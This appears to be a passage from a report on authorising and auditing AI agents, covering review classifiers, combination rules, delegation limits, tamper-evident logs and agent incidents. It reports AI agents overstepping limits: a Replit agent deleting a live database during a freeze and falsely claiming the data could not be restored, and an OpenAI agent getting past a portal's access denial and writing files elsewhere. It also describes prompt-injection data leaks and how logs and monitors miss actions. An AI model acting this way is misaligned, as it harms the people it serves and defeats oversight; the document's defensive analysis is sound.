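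| Source of the rates | Violations detected | Permitted actions flagged | Total flags | Real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 1% | 104 | 4 |
| Claude Code's classifier on real actions | 83% | 0.4% | 44 | 4 |
| Claude Code on vague requests | 19% | 19.8% | 1,980 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B on formal access rules | 99.8% | 1.3% | 135 | 5 |
| Average of 30 set-ups in SteerBench-Work | 99% | 28.1% | 2,814 | 5 |

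Someone who finds that 100 of 104 flags are false may start to dismiss them without looking, as users do with permission prompts. For half the flags to be real at a detection rate of 80%, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%, a tenth of the rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions.

If five of 10,000 actions are violations, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 4,500 actions.

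The shop can do better by choosing which actions the model reviews. Suppose it selects 500 refunds with a warning sign, such as no record of returned goods, and these include four of the five violations. At the original rates, the model would flag about eight refunds, of which three would be violations. A person could investigate all eight properly, but the shop would miss two violations instead of one.

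## Scope exceeded across several actions or several agents

A reviewer who checks each outcome only against its own approval can miss violations of limits that apply to several actions together. Suppose the shop owner lets the refund agent read the customer file for order histories, and lets it email outside addresses to answer customers and couriers. At 10:02 the agent reads the file. At 10:05 it follows an instruction hidden in a complaint and emails 900 names and addresses to a stranger.

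The gateway allowed both requests, and each outcome matches its approval. The owner would never have let the customer file leave the shop, but she set limits for each tool separately, so neither action breaks one. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a token permitting "read documents" and "send email" contains no rule against using the two together to send out confidential data.

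A better reviewer doesn't help much if it still sees one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine language models on ten scenarios, each run three times, in which a leak showed only when two executions of the agent were compared. When the models judged single actions, eight blocked nothing in any of the 30 runs, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked at least one action in three of them. All nine caught every run of a control case in which a single execution showed the problem openly. When the models saw both executions of the harder cases, eight caught the leak in all 30 runs and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17, so most of them had missed the leaks earlier because they lacked information.

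A reviewer can recover some of it by sorting the records by session, so that everything the agent did on one task is listed in order. The customer file and the email then appear three minutes apart, and the reviewer can open the email to check its contents. This requires a session or task identifier on every record. Munoz's minimum fields for a Permit include a project but no session, so the shop would have to add one.

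### Rules on combinations

The shop can also make the forbidden combination a rule that the gateway applies before the email is sent. In Muruaga's design, every tool belongs to an action type, such as "read" or "send external", and the gateway lists the types used during the session. Each rule names two types that may not both occur. Once the agent has read the customer file, the gateway blocks external email but still allows a message to a colleague. If "read" also covers the price list, the rule will block harmless emails too, so the shop needs a separate type for reading personal data.

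An agent could get around a ban on certain pairs of actions by copying the details into a shared document and sending that document through an internal channel. The gateway therefore also records the order of actions and can block the last step of a longer forbidden sequence.

Muruaga proves that if every forbidden result requires at least one banned pair of actions, no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden result, because the gateway would have refused whichever action in the pair came second. The proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time. If one agent asks to read at the same moment that another asks to send, and the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it will allow both.

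The design allows an exception to the ban on a pair of action types if the task that the owner declared at the start explicitly includes both. The shop's refund agent needs to read the customer file and email customers, so the exception could remove the protection that would have stopped the email at 10:05. Bans on longer sequences have no such exception.

The combination rules belong to one of six checks, and the gateway refuses any request that fails one of them:

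| Check | What must hold before the action runs |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent is one of those to whom the owner's permission passed |
| Scope | The request is within the agent's limits and budgets and completes no banned combination |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy |
| Approval | An action that scores high for damage, irreversibility and sensitivity has a single-use approval for exactly this request |
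| Evidence | The gateway can write its record first |
| Intent | The action fits the task that the owner declared |

Muruaga claims that the evidence check makes the audit trail complete, which can be true only of actions that pass through the gateway.

### Tests of Bounded Agents

Muruaga, an independent researcher, used three public collections of attacks on agents. For AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat software, he inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), he tested only whether the rules would block the attacker's tool.

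| Collection | Kind of attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (609 pairs of task and attack) | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| | Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| | Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent (1,054 cases) | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
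| ASB (400 attack tools) | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |

The direct-harm attacks that still worked in InjecAgent each needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. A rule on combinations can't stop a single permitted action, such as a €90 refund to the wrong customer. The design also doesn't check the values in a request, such as the recipient, which Muruaga leaves to other tools. *ToolFence* (2026) is one design that checks these values. For a payment, it can require the recipient to come from a particular field in the result of an earlier tool call, so that the agent can't choose one freely.

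Other attacks succeeded because the action types were too coarse or wrongly assigned. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, 14 were of the same type as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event during a task that also wrote to the calendar. The other four deleted files, and no rule banned deleting after reading. In ASB, 60 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labeled "write".

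The result also depends on a complete list of rules. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. Each setting's list had only three to nine pairs, so a person could review one carefully. But his measure of their coverage counts only the forbidden results that somebody thought to write down.

An attacker can also split the work between sessions, because the gateway starts a new list for each one. If the agent reads the customer file on Monday and sends the email in a new session on Tuesday, the gateway allows both. A reviewer who keeps the records from both days can still connect the two actions if the records identify the agent and the file.

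The checks also stopped some legitimate work. Over 949 AgentDojo pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks with all the checks on, or 8.6 points fewer when the test simulated a person who approved the high-impact requests. Progent, an earlier system with hand-written rules for each tool, also reduced successful attacks to 0% in Muruaga's comparison, and users' tasks succeeded about as often with it, so his results don't show that rules on combinations are the only way to stop these attacks. All the test cases are synthetic, and nobody has reported how the design performs in a working business.

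### Permission passed from one agent to another

The refund agent may hand part of its list to another agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), whether a tool call is permitted then depends on the authority, task, data and time limits attached to the whole chain of principals. If the second agent could have broader permissions than the first, the first could escape its limits by delegating.

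The July revision of Munoz's draft introduces what he calls authority lineage. A child Permit must identify its parent cryptographically and commit to a statement of its own limits. It must also name the rules for comparing those limits with the parent's, and include or refer to evidence of the parent's limits. The information about limits is needed because a child could identify its parent correctly and still claim more authority than the parent had.

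Suppose the main agent has a Permit for the day's returns and asks for two child Permits, one for an agent handling lamps and one for an agent handling kettles. Under the comparison rules, each child's amount may be no higher than the parent's, its orders must all be on the parent's list, and it must expire no later than the parent.

| Limit | Main agent | Lamp agent | Kettle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
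| Amount of each refund | Up to €100 | Up to €60 | Up to €60 |
| Target | 31 orders on the returns list | The 12 lamp orders on that list | The 8 kettle orders on that list |
| Time | Until 17:00 | Until 15:00 | Until 18:00 |
| Result | | Narrower | Broader in time |

The kettle agent's Permit fails because of the extra hour, and its lower amount can't make up for that. Munoz's software would refuse to issue a Permit broader than its parent and would record the refusal.

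An outside verifier may not be able to repeat the whole comparison, because it can test only the fields listed in the published rules. If the rules listed the amount and the target but not the time, the verifier would find the kettle agent's Permit narrower on both listed fields and could not tell that it ran until 18:00. The published list for Munoz's own software omits some of the fields that the issuer enforces, and the draft doesn't say which. A reviewer has to trust that the issuer compared those fields properly.

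Munoz recommends that issuers publish every field they enforce, which would let a reviewer see how much a verdict covers. A verdict of "narrower in amount and target, time not checked" would be more accurate than "narrower". If the verifier can't obtain the parent Permit or apply the rules, it must not report success. The rules also have to be exact, because two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same child Permit if one read "17:00" as Paris time and the other as London time. A companion draft by Munoz on the IETF's site adds the agent's verified identity and the claims in its token to the evidence for checking a parent and child.

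Comparing each child agent's permissions with its parent's can also miss a combined total that exceeds the parent's limit. Suppose the main agent may refund €1,000 a day and creates three child agents, each with a daily limit of €1,000. No child's limit is higher than the main agent's, but together the children could refund €3,000 a day.

Muruaga's gateway doesn't rely on agents to request suitable limits. It computes the child's scope by combining the parent's scope, S₁, with the scope of the child's role, S₂:

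S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent's scope lists the resources, action types and classes of data it may use, and the combinations that are banned. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent may use only what both scopes permit and must obey the bans in both. The gateway keeps one history for the session, so it can also refuse to let one agent send an email after another has read the customer file. All 99 of Muruaga's test scenarios, with chains of two to eight handovers, gave the expected result.

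He also limits how much harm each agent could do. Every resource has a damage score from 0 to 1, and by default an agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If the main agent has a ceiling of 1, its child has 0.7, which is too low to send one external email at the sample score of 0.78. Anything the parent has already used counts against the child. His proof that the possible damage can't grow covers a single chain of delegation, so a shop with three agents working side by side should also keep one running total for all of them.

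### Goals that an agent sets itself

During a long job, an agent may change its own plan. If a refund fails because the customer's card has expired, the agent might decide to pay the customer another way and then look for their bank details. Nobody gave it these goals. If each new step uses a permitted tool, a check on tools alone won't reveal that the job has changed.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires permission for the change of plan itself. In its example, an agent investigating why a software release failed may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected version. It must not send customers to an unreviewed version. A safe plan takes the three steps in that order. In the unsafe plan, the agent skips the review and redefines success as "production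 responds". Both plans end with the same permitted action, so a gateway that checks only that action must allow both or block both.

The owner, or a trusted policy service, first approves a root contract. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources, any outstanding obligations, and the condition for finishing. It has to be in structured form, not free text. Whenever the agent wants to add, replace or delegate a goal, it submits the new plan with evidence that the plan stays within the contract. The central condition is:

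K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

K_new is the set of action sequences that the new plan could produce, and K_parent is the set still open under the current goal. L is the set that the root contract permits, t is the sequence of actions the agent has already taken, and t⁻¹L is the set of continuations the contract still permits after t. Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, t⁻¹L contains "record a review, then direct traffic" but not "direct traffic" alone. The gateway therefore rejects the plan to direct traffic without a review before any customer reaches the unreviewed version.

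The gateway can allow the plan, deny it, require a new authorisation because the policy or the facts have changed, or report that it can't decide. The plan takes effect only if it is allowed, and the gateway checks each outside action again when that action runs. Every decision, including a refusal, produces a typed receipt, which is a record with fixed fields for the inputs, the versions, the decision and the reason. Each receipt is linked by digest to the previous one.

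A separate program then replays the receipts from the root contract and the starting state, without using the gateway's decision code. It agreed with the gateway on all 96 test cases and rejected all 2,692 records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In 1,631 of these records, they had recomputed the outer digests, so a digest check alone might have passed them. However, the same researchers wrote both programs and could have made the same mistake about the rules in each.

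The test cases were 48 pairs, each with one sound job and one in which the plan had drifted outside the contract. Zhu and Wang compared their method with several simpler ones:

| Method | Drifted jobs that went through, of 48 | Drifted jobs that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
| Check of each step's declared purpose | 39 | 33 |
| Check of the full history and all planned steps | 11 | 0 |
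| Zhu and Wang's full method | 0 | 0 |

Asking the agent to declare a purpose for each step prevented none of the 33 worst results. A check of the final state found all 33, but only after the damage was done. The check of history and planned steps prevented all 33. It let through 11 jobs that had broken other limits: five used resources outside their scope, five relied on outdated permission, and one lacked the evidence needed to combine parallel work. The full method also completed all 48 sound jobs.

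These figures show that the method works as designed on cases its authors wrote. The 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures, and no language model proposed the plans, so the tests don't measure how often real agents drift or how many of their useful plan changes the gateway would refuse. The safety proof also assumes that every outside action passes through the gateway.

Parallel work also limits the size of job the software can analyze, because the software has to check every order in which the steps could happen. Two agents with five steps each can interleave them in 252 ways, and three such agents in 756,756. The software stops at 4,096 combinations and reports the result as undecided. It also compares resources only by name, so it wouldn't detect that three child agents with €1,000 each could spend €3,000 in total.

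Somebody still has to write the contract. If the shop's contract didn't mention faulty goods, a plan to refund the customer who found his lamp cheaper elsewhere would pass this check too.

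## Altered records and actions that were never recorded

The comparisons so far assume that the records are accurate and complete. An operator that wants to hide a €400 refund could edit the record afterwards or never write one. Cryptography makes an edit much harder to hide but helps very little with a missing record, because a signature or digest can cover only an entry that exists.

### Changing a record after writing it

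Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints each expose different changes:

| What somebody does to the records | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Changes €400 to €40 in a signed record, without the private key | The signature no longer matches |
| Deletes one entry from the middle of a hash chain | The next entry's digest no longer matches |
| Deletes the last ten entries | A copy of the latest digest that somebody else kept |
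| Rewrites the chain and signs it again with the operator's key | An earlier checkpoint that somebody else kept |
| Shows one chain to the auditor and another to the insurer | A comparison of the two readers' checkpoints |
| Never writes the entry | None of these |

Deletions at the end of a chain are easy to overlook. Suppose the refund sent at 17:04, after the owner's time limit, was the last entry of the day. If the operator deletes it, every remaining entry still matches the one before it, and the record numbers have no gap. Muruaga acknowledges that his hash chain can't reveal such a deletion. He recommends regularly publishing the latest digest, so that a shortened chain would no longer contain the published digest.

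A chain also protects only what its digests cover. In Munoz's software, each link covers an entry's identifying fields and the previous link, while a separate periodic digest covers the entry's contents. A reviewer who recomputed only the links could miss a change to the contents, such as an altered amount. Munoz's July revision therefore requires a log to protect the contents too, either in the links or in a signed checkpoint, and to specify how a verifier should check them.

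Checking this kind of chain can be slow. To prove that the log contains a particular Permit, the operator supplies every entry between it and a signed checkpoint, and the reviewer recomputes the digest of each one, so 10,000 entries require 10,000 digests. Many transparency logs instead use a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until one remains. A proof in a tree of 10,000 entries needs only about 14 digests. Munoz chose the chain because it is simpler, and suggests frequent checkpoints to keep the proofs short.

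### When the operator runs the log

Rhodes and Kang assume that nobody has compromised the recorder's key, so their guarantees do not cover an operator who rewrites the chain and signs it again.

Munoz requires a company that both issues Permits and runs the log to publish that fact and list the keys it uses for each role. A reviewer can then see that both sets of signatures come from one company, but the disclosure doesn't prevent the company from rewriting them.

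The company could also keep two versions of the log. The auditor's version might include the gateway's 20 refusals, while the insurer's omits them because they make the agent look unreliable. Each chain is consistent, so each reader's checks succeed. This is called log equivocation, and Munoz accepts that his design doesn't prevent it by itself. He recommends that independent witnesses, such as timestamping services or notaries, vouch for the checkpoints. His company's software gets timestamps from at least two services and also publishes the checkpoints in outside storage.

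Timestamps alone are a weak defence here. A timestamping service signs whatever digest it receives without comparing it with earlier ones, so the operator could get valid timestamps for both versions. Publication works better if the auditor and the insurer look in the same place and the operator can't replace the files there. The two could also email each other the checkpoints they received. Two different checkpoints for the same position, both signed by the operator, would be strong evidence against it.

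### What the records reveal about people

A record detailed enough to show that a refund went to the wrong customer also contains information about customers. Replacing the details with a digest may not hide them. If the shop has 400 recent orders and pays refunds of up to €100, there are about four million combinations of order and amount. A laptop can compute a digest for each in seconds, so anyone with the order list could work out which refund a digest represents. The secret random data that Munoz recommends would prevent this.

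Munoz's procedure for computing the digest removes credentials from the request but not personal information. If the agent writes "customer in hospital" in the refund's reason field, the digest covers that text too. He recommends a separate check to keep such details out, and pseudonyms where a Permit's subject is a person. Even then, somebody might identify a customer by combining log entries, for example if one customer number appears repeatedly under a policy called "hardship refunds". The shop should therefore restrict who can read the log as well as what goes into it.

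Deletion is difficult too, because removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log. If a customer asks the shop to erase her details, any that are in the log have to stay. The shop can avoid this by keeping the details in an ordinary database and putting only a randomised digest of them in the log. If it later deletes the details and the random data, the digest reveals practically nothing. The digest is then useless to a reviewer as well, so the shop should keep the details and the random data until the period for disputes has passed.

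### One claim about emails in five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines omission by following one claim as the available records change. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao, who also led the CatchBench tests, invented the records for teaching, and nobody ran an agent.

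The chapter builds on *Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework for judging one action at a time. A claim about a whole set of actions, such as every email, takes more preparation. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if somebody has specified four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records to be used and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The parties must also be able to obtain those records.

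The firm's statement specifies none of these, so Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, issued by the authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. A client who hears that the firm passed should therefore ask which claim the auditor tested.

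The agent, the authorisation server and the mail server each write a log. The mail server handles every external email and computes the digest of each attachment itself. The auditor judges the claim supported if the evidence shows that the records include every relevant email and that each email met the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one relevant email broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

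| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step but no limit on recipients | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment of email tx-19 | This email met P-7 |
| C | A confirmation and a delivery for email tx-23, but no grant in a complete log | March claim contradicted |
| D | No grant in the agent's entry for email tx-31, and a gap in the authorisation server's log | This email undecidable |
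| E | Four emails in the mail server's log, but only three in the agent's signed log | Fourth email undecidable |

In State A, the auditor can tell that the agent was able to email anyone, but not whether it sent anything in March.

In State B, the authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail server logged its delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching attachment. These records establish only that this one email complied. To support the March claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

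In State C, the agent emailed a press address on 6 March after somebody clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period when the server could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains no such grant. P-7 requires one, so the claim fails regardless of what the agent did during the rest of March. Zhao's verdict doesn't settle whether the user wanted to send the email or who is legally responsible.

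State D looks similar, but the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The missing grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

Under this rule, a firm could benefit from bad record-keeping, because losing an incriminating log changes the auditor's finding from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao has the auditor report the lost log as a separate failing, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle this in the contract, for example by specifying that any email with a missing record counts as unapproved.

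The agent's log in State E has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but it has no entry for an email that the mail server delivered. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The authorisation server has no grant for the email. If the agent sent it, the agent broke P-7, but if a person did, the March claim doesn't cover it. The mail server could settle the question by recording which program connected to it.

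### Why an operator's own records can't prove compliance

An agent could produce the same log for March in two ways. It could send emails a and b, each with a valid grant, and log both. Or it could also send email c without a grant and leave c out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell these cases apart, so must give both the same verdict on the claim that every email was permitted. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

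Zhao extends this argument to any log that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) could hand over. A sound rule returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. But whenever the claim is true, the same log could have come from a month with an unrecorded violation, which would make the claim false. A sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported".

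Signing the log does not reveal unrecorded emails, because the recorded entries have the same signatures and digests whether or not the agent sent other emails. An outside checkpoint would show that nobody had changed the entries since they were submitted, but not that every email had an entry.

The claim is easier to disprove because it covers every email, so a single exception makes it false. The records must reliably tie that email to the agent. The auditor also needs a complete grant log that the audited party can't alter, because the violation is the absence of a grant. If both conditions are met, the claim is false even if other records are missing.

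A similar argument applies to approvals. If the policy requires a person to approve the recipient, but the independent records show only that she approved "an email", she may have approved a different recipient. The records would be the same either way, so the auditor can't return "supported".

These results depend on a model with several assumptions:

| Zhao's assumption | What could happen if it is false |
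|---|---|
| The audited party may leave out an action, but never records one that it didn't take | An invented entry could contradict a true claim |
| An independent writer accurately records what passes through it | A faulty mail log could lead to a wrong verdict |
| The audited party can't alter or forge an independent record | The team could delete email c from the mail log |
| An approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder | The agent could approve its own grant in the manager's open browser |

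The result about "supported" still holds if the audited party is more dishonest than Zhao assumes. Such a party could produce the same log in even more situations, so the auditor could infer even less from it. A verdict of "contradicted" needs more care, because it could rest on an invented entry. In State C, the mail server's own log at least confirms that the email existed.

An accountant might find this standard too strict, because "supported" requires evidence that rules out every possible violation, whereas financial auditors work from samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao doesn't address sampling or tolerable error. A careful team's log can make it very likely that the agent complied, but how likely depends on how much the auditor trusts the team, and signing the log doesn't increase that trust. Zhao hasn't tested the method. The chapter proposes testing it by planting known violations,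 deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting the wrong verdicts.

### A second record outside the agent's software

*Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), tested what an outside record adds. A harness is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it normally also writes the log. The study ran five coding harnesses on 14 tasks with models from three companies, for a total of 364 runs.

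They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the code behind each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, but no person checked this finding.

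Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain by adding one to the log of the harness aider and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain flagged none of the 28 runs, and couldn't have, because aider computed each digest from the record it had just written, whether or not that record was true.

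Dai and colleagues flagged all 28 cases by keeping a separate ledger. They routed all traffic between the harness and the model through a program that copied every message, and they also logged every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Events missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries that appeared only in that record were inventions or rewrites.

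In those 28 runs the researchers knew in advance what was false. For harder tests, they made one small change to each of many other records, and repaired their method until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copies even with the originals beside them. They gave some of these records to people and models, without the ledger, and checked others against the ledger:

| Who or what checked the record | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
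|---|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Outside ledger, runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% (109 of 115) | 32%, or 1% after later changes to the rules |
| Outside ledger, runs with GPT-5.5 | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row is the most convincing because the researchers fixed all their rules before those runs began. In the row above it, they reduced the false alarms from 37 records to one only after reading the records and adding exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The zero in the last row counts only inventions and rewrites. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 records, and in each case the harness had dropped something.

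That harness was an unaltered copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the whole reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the refusal. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so no unauthorised action went unrecorded, but a reviewer looking for refused requests would not have found them.

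The models also overestimated how well other evidence supported their answers. Dai and colleagues asked each model to quote the passages behind its answer and say whether those passages rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The share of quotations that the models labeled as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check. When a reviewing model reports that the log corroborates a claim, its evidence may therefore be only the agent's own words.

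Dai and colleagues tested the ledger comparison by giving a model the rules and asking it to add false statements that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because that sentence did appear in the ledger. They then changed the rules so that each ledger entry could match only one sentence, and caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

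A ledger of messages can also contain false information. In another test, the researchers changed the results of failed software tests to passes before either the model or the log received them, so the copied messages agreed with the false record. The operating system had separately logged that the test program ended with an error, which exposed all 11 false results. For the refund agent, this means the shop needs a record from wherever the money moves, in addition to a copy of everything the model read and wrote.

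Dai and colleagues assume that whoever keeps the ledger is honest. They could check this for the GPT-5.5 runs because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. They also blocked every network route except the one through the logging program. Few companies control their agents this tightly, and the tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. The ledger also adds to the privacy problem, since it holds everything the agent sent to the model and has to be slightly larger than the records it checks.

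### Comparing in both directions

The payment company already keeps a ledger of a shop's refunds, so the shop doesn't need to build one. Suppose the company's list for the day shows 383 refunds, while the shop has 380 outcome records. Two of the extra refunds match approvals that had no outcome, so the software had lost their outcome records. The other two approvals without an outcome don't appear on the list, so no money moved. The third extra refund, €75 at 22:40, matches nothing in the shop's records.

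The reviewer found that refund only by starting from the payment company's list. Starting from the shop's own records would have tested whether each recorded refund really happened. Auditors call the first a test of completeness and the second a test of occurrence. Zhao recommends doing both routinely.

The shop can't leave this to the software that writes the records. Munoz reports that his company's software later checks for missing Closure Records, but that this check doesn't complete or flag a Permit if its request never reached the usage report. He also writes that a transparency log moves the problem of unrecorded actions without solving it, and that comparing the log with independent records can reduce the problem but never fully remove it.

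Each independent record covers only one kind of action. The payment company's list would not show whether the agent had sent a replacement kettle, issued a store voucher or emailed the customer file. Zhao therefore wants every deployment to name a second writer for each class of important action. For emails, this might be the mail server, but the server would not record anything the agent sent through a webmail site. Some actions, such as reading a file that the agent has already copied, may leave no outside trace.

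### Credentials that only one component holds

As with the fourth email in State E, the question is who made the €75 refund at 22:40. If the agent and three employees share one login, the payment company's list doesn't show which of them did. Giving the agent its own credentials would solve this. If a separate component held those credentials and recorded every action before performing it, it would also be harder for the agent to act without leaving a record.

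Rhodes and Kang base their assumption that the log is complete on a design of this kind. They call the component that performs actions the Effector and the component that writes the log the Recorder. Their proof needs four conditions:

1. Every lasting change within the system's declared boundary requires the Effector's credentials.
2. Before making a change, the Effector sends an entry to the Recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
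3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

Under conditions 1 and 3, every change m has to go through the Effector. Under condition 2, the Effector must first obtain a sealed entry e, and under condition 4 nobody can forge the seal. Every change therefore has an earlier entry:

Seal(e) < Commit(m)

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the conditions. In the shop, the employees' shared login breaks condition 3. The owner could exclude her staff by declaring a boundary that covers only the agent's refunds, but the agent might still find the staff password in a saved file. A leaked credential has the same effect, and Rhodes and Kang count it towards ε_tc, their term for a missing record.

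An outside reviewer has a harder job than the shop, because inspecting a log can't rule out other keys. The payment company could help by listing every active key and login with permission to make refunds. If the list contained only the Effector's key, the reviewer would have good evidence that the third condition held on that day. But if the agent's own team runs the Effector and the Recorder, the log is still kept by the party being audited, so Zhao's argument applies to it.

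### Muruaga's claim of a complete audit trail

Muruaga claims that the audit trail in his Bounded Agents design is complete because "no executed action lacks evidence". The gateway writes an entry before each action, and blocks the action if it can't reach the store that holds the entries. This sensible rule prevents the agent from acting unrecorded while the logging system is down.

However, the claim can cover only actions that pass through the gateway. Muruaga describes the gateway as the only route to the tools. But unlike Rhodes and Kang, he doesn't list exclusive credentials among his requirements, so a second API key could let the agent bypass the gateway. His tests couldn't have revealed such a bypass, because he built the checks into the part of the test software that runs every tool call.

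The writing step also needs more detail. One passage requires the gateway to confirm only that the store is reachable, while another describes the gateway committing the entry before the action. Only the second rule would justify the claim, because a reachable store can still fail to save the entry. The developer should make the gateway wait for confirmation that the store has saved it.

Muruaga also claims that nobody can remove an entry undetected, but this depends on the append-only store, because his hash chain can't reveal the deletion of its last entries. He assumes that no attacker can compromise the store. That assumption may be reasonable against a hijacked agent, the attacker he has in mind, but an auditor also has to consider an operator that controls the store.

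The design therefore supports only the claim that every action that went through a working gateway has an entry, as long as nobody has tampered with the store. To show that the agent did nothing else, the shop would still need the payment company's list, the mail server's log, and a similar outside record for every other kind of action the agent can take.

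## What paired records would have shown in four incidents

The refund agents are invented, but real agents have also gone beyond what their operators wanted. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public evidence to consider whether paired records would have helped. The published accounts don't include an authorisation record and an outcome record for each action, so any answer is an inference. Most of the accounts also come from the organisations involved, which had reasons to present themselves well.

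### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, he had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out from the application and the agent's replies, apparently within about a day. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

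According to UT Austin's slides, the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and the agent still had working access to the live database. If the authorisation record had listed only that access, the deletion would have matched the record and a reviewer would have found no violation. If somebody had written the freeze into the grant, as "no changes to the live database until Lemkin lifts this", any reviewer could have checked the deletion against it. A gateway that enforced the limit would probably have blocked the deletion and recorded the refusal.

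Paired records would probably not have revealed that the statement about the restore was false. An outcome record shows what the database returned when the agent deleted the data, not whether a backup exists. If the statement had been labeled as coming from the agent's own software, Lemkin would at least have known how little to rely on it. He had to try the restore to find out whether the statement was true.

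Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation is a better remedy for this kind of accident than any record, because an agent working on a test copy can't delete the live data.

### The Medicare portal: 84 days

In an internal evaluation, OpenAI's researchers had an agent look for information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026, an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, denied some of the agent's requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. How it did so is not public.

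The files it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no individual patients' data, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports. OpenAI said its own review found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while searching past activity for misbehaviour by its models. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Of the 84 days, 54 passed before OpenAI knew of the access and another 30 before it told the Australian government. OpenAI attributed the 30 days to validating and investigating the facts. The government's own systems had not detected the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*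 (2026).

Since OpenAI could work out in August what the agent had done in June, it must have kept some record of the agent's actions. But it seems not to have promptly compared that record with a set of limits. The reports describe the agent's task but not its limits. If its permissions had allowed it only to read public pages, that comparison would have flagged writing a file to somebody else's server by the type of action, without anyone having to judge what the agent was trying to do. An even simpler rule could have flagged any run in which a website refused a request and the agent later obtained the same material.

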